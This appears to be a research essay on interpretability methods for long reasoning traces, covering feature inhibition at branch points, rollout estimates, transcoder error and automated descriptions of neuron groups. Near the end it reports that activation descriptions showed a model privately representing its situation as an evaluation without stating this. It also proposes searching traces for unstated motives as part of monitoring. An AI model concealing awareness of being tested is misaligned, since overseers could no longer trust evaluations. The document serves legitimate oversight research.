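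In the example of plans A and B, suppose a single token decides the plan. The feature raises the probability of plan A from 0.2 to 0.8. The logit difference between the plans therefore rises from −1.39 to 1.39, so a perfect graph would give the feature an edge of 2.77. Removing the feature should then lower the probability of plan A by 0.6.

The prediction also requires knowing how much the choice of plan affects the answer, which the graph can't show. To measure this, one forces each of the two tokens in turn and lets the model continue. If the answer is "yes" in 90% of rollouts after plan A and 10% after plan B, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted change in the probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

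With more than two likely tokens at the branch point, the prediction is

change = Σ [p(w; feature on) − p(w; feature off)] · r(w)

where p(w) is the probability of token w and r(w) is the share of rollouts that answer "yes" after it.

Once the graph has identified the feature, a single forward pass with the feature inhibited gives the new probabilities directly, so the 0.6 doesn't have to come from the graph. Comparing these probabilities with the graph's prediction is a useful test of the graph.

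In the last comparison, inhibiting the feature only while the model chooses the plan tests nothing. As long as the software then recomputes the KV cache without the inhibition, so that later tokens don't read the altered activations, the rules of probability guarantee that the measured change in the answer will match the formula, apart from sampling error. If the feature is also inhibited for the rest of the trace, the result can differ from the prediction. A difference would mean that the feature also acts at later branch points, or that it affects the answer through attention.

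Finding the branch point by resampling every sentence takes about 30 million tokens, but the steps after that take far fewer. With 100 rollouts after each plan and 100 each with the feature on and off, that is 400 rollouts, or about 840,000 tokens at the average length in *Thought Anchors*. The measured change would have a standard error of about 0.06.

### When one branch point is not enough

A model may change its plan after writing it. Suppose that after writing plan B, the model reconsiders once and switches to plan A with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 with the feature on and 0.2 with it off. With the feature on, the model ends up following plan A 96% of the time and answers "yes" in 86.8% of runs. With the feature off throughout, it ends up following plan A 36% of the time and answers "yes" in 38.8% of runs. The total effect on the answer is again 0.48.

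Studying only the first choice would give a much smaller estimate. In rollouts with the feature on, runs that begin with plan B usually switch to plan A later, so 74% of them answer "yes", compared with 90% of runs that begin with plan A. The first choice therefore seems to change the probability of "yes" by only 0.16, and the predicted effect is 0.6 × 0.16, or about 0.10. Inhibiting the feature throughout would reveal the discrepancy, but it wouldn't show where the second choice was made.

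If an influence is spread over many sentences, like that of the professor's hint in *Thought Branches*, the effect at each branch point may be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Researchers could still inhibit a feature throughout and measure how the answers change, but they would need another way to choose the feature, perhaps by looking for features that recur in graphs from many similar places.

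The first differing token can also be hard to find. In the base-16 problem, the decisive sentence begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate". One alternative, which begins "Let me try converting", differs from the first word but leads to the same plan and answer. Other continuations might begin with the same words but lead to different answers. Testing three options at every token of a 29-token sentence, with 30 rollouts each, would take 2,610 rollouts, or about 5 million tokens.

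### How errors accumulate

Joining graphs compounds the errors of the transcoders. Suppose error nodes account for 30% of the influence in every graph. In a chain of five graphs, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the influence would reach the question without passing through an error node. GraphGhost's merged graphs have no weights, so they don't show this loss. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that noisy tracing can create false links and miss real ones.

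The combined procedure avoids most of this compounding because it uses a graph only at the branch point, and the original model generates everything that follows. An inaccurate graph may still lead to testing the wrong features, or features that have little effect when changed. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model. These connections could help researchers choose which features to test first.

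Another way to reduce transcoder error is to trace the model's own MLP neurons instead, as Arora and colleagues do. The neurons' activations need no approximation, though the method still treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constant multipliers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in current models are understandable as they are, and that researchers misread the early evidence to the contrary. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, tracing neurons is more promising than many researchers thought.

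### Having software describe the graph

Very few graphs may be needed. Du and colleagues found that about 2% of steps clearly changed the odds of Qwen3-1.7B's answer. At that rate, a trace of 144 sentences would have about three such sentences, though this is only a rough guide because they used a different model and longer steps. Each graph could still be very large, because a branch point halfway through the trace has some 2,000 tokens before it. Someone also has to work out what the features do.

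ADAG automates this last task. For each neuron in a graph, the software calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much it contributed to each of the leading logits. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's values from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

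Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, using eight groups of neurons assembled by hand. On average, the software's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of a group's effects on the output, the software scored 0.81 and the expert scored 0.65. The software had an advantage because it could write 20 descriptions of each group and keep the highest-scoring one.

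At a branch point, one would need the contributions to each logit, because they include words the model could have written but didn't. The researcher still has to make some choices. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for the question about capitals and 20 for the medical prompt. A good score means only that the description predicts the values in the graph. C16 and C8 changed the replies in the opposite direction from what their correlations suggested, so descriptions written by the software need the same checks as those written by a person.

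### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the attribution graphs now in common use, no longer puts most of its effort into complete accounts of mechanisms. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is the growing need to investigate why models misbehave, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

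According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to produce written descriptions of activations. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

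For a long trace, such a description could replace much of the work of reading a graph. Someone could translate the activations just before a branch point and look for a plan, or for a motive that isn't stated in the trace. But describing what an activation contains doesn't show that the content affected the next word. The second model might help test this, because it turns text back into activations. One could delete the motive from the description, put the rebuilt activation into the original model and resample the rest of the trace. The reconstruction would have to be accurate enough not to change the answers by itself.
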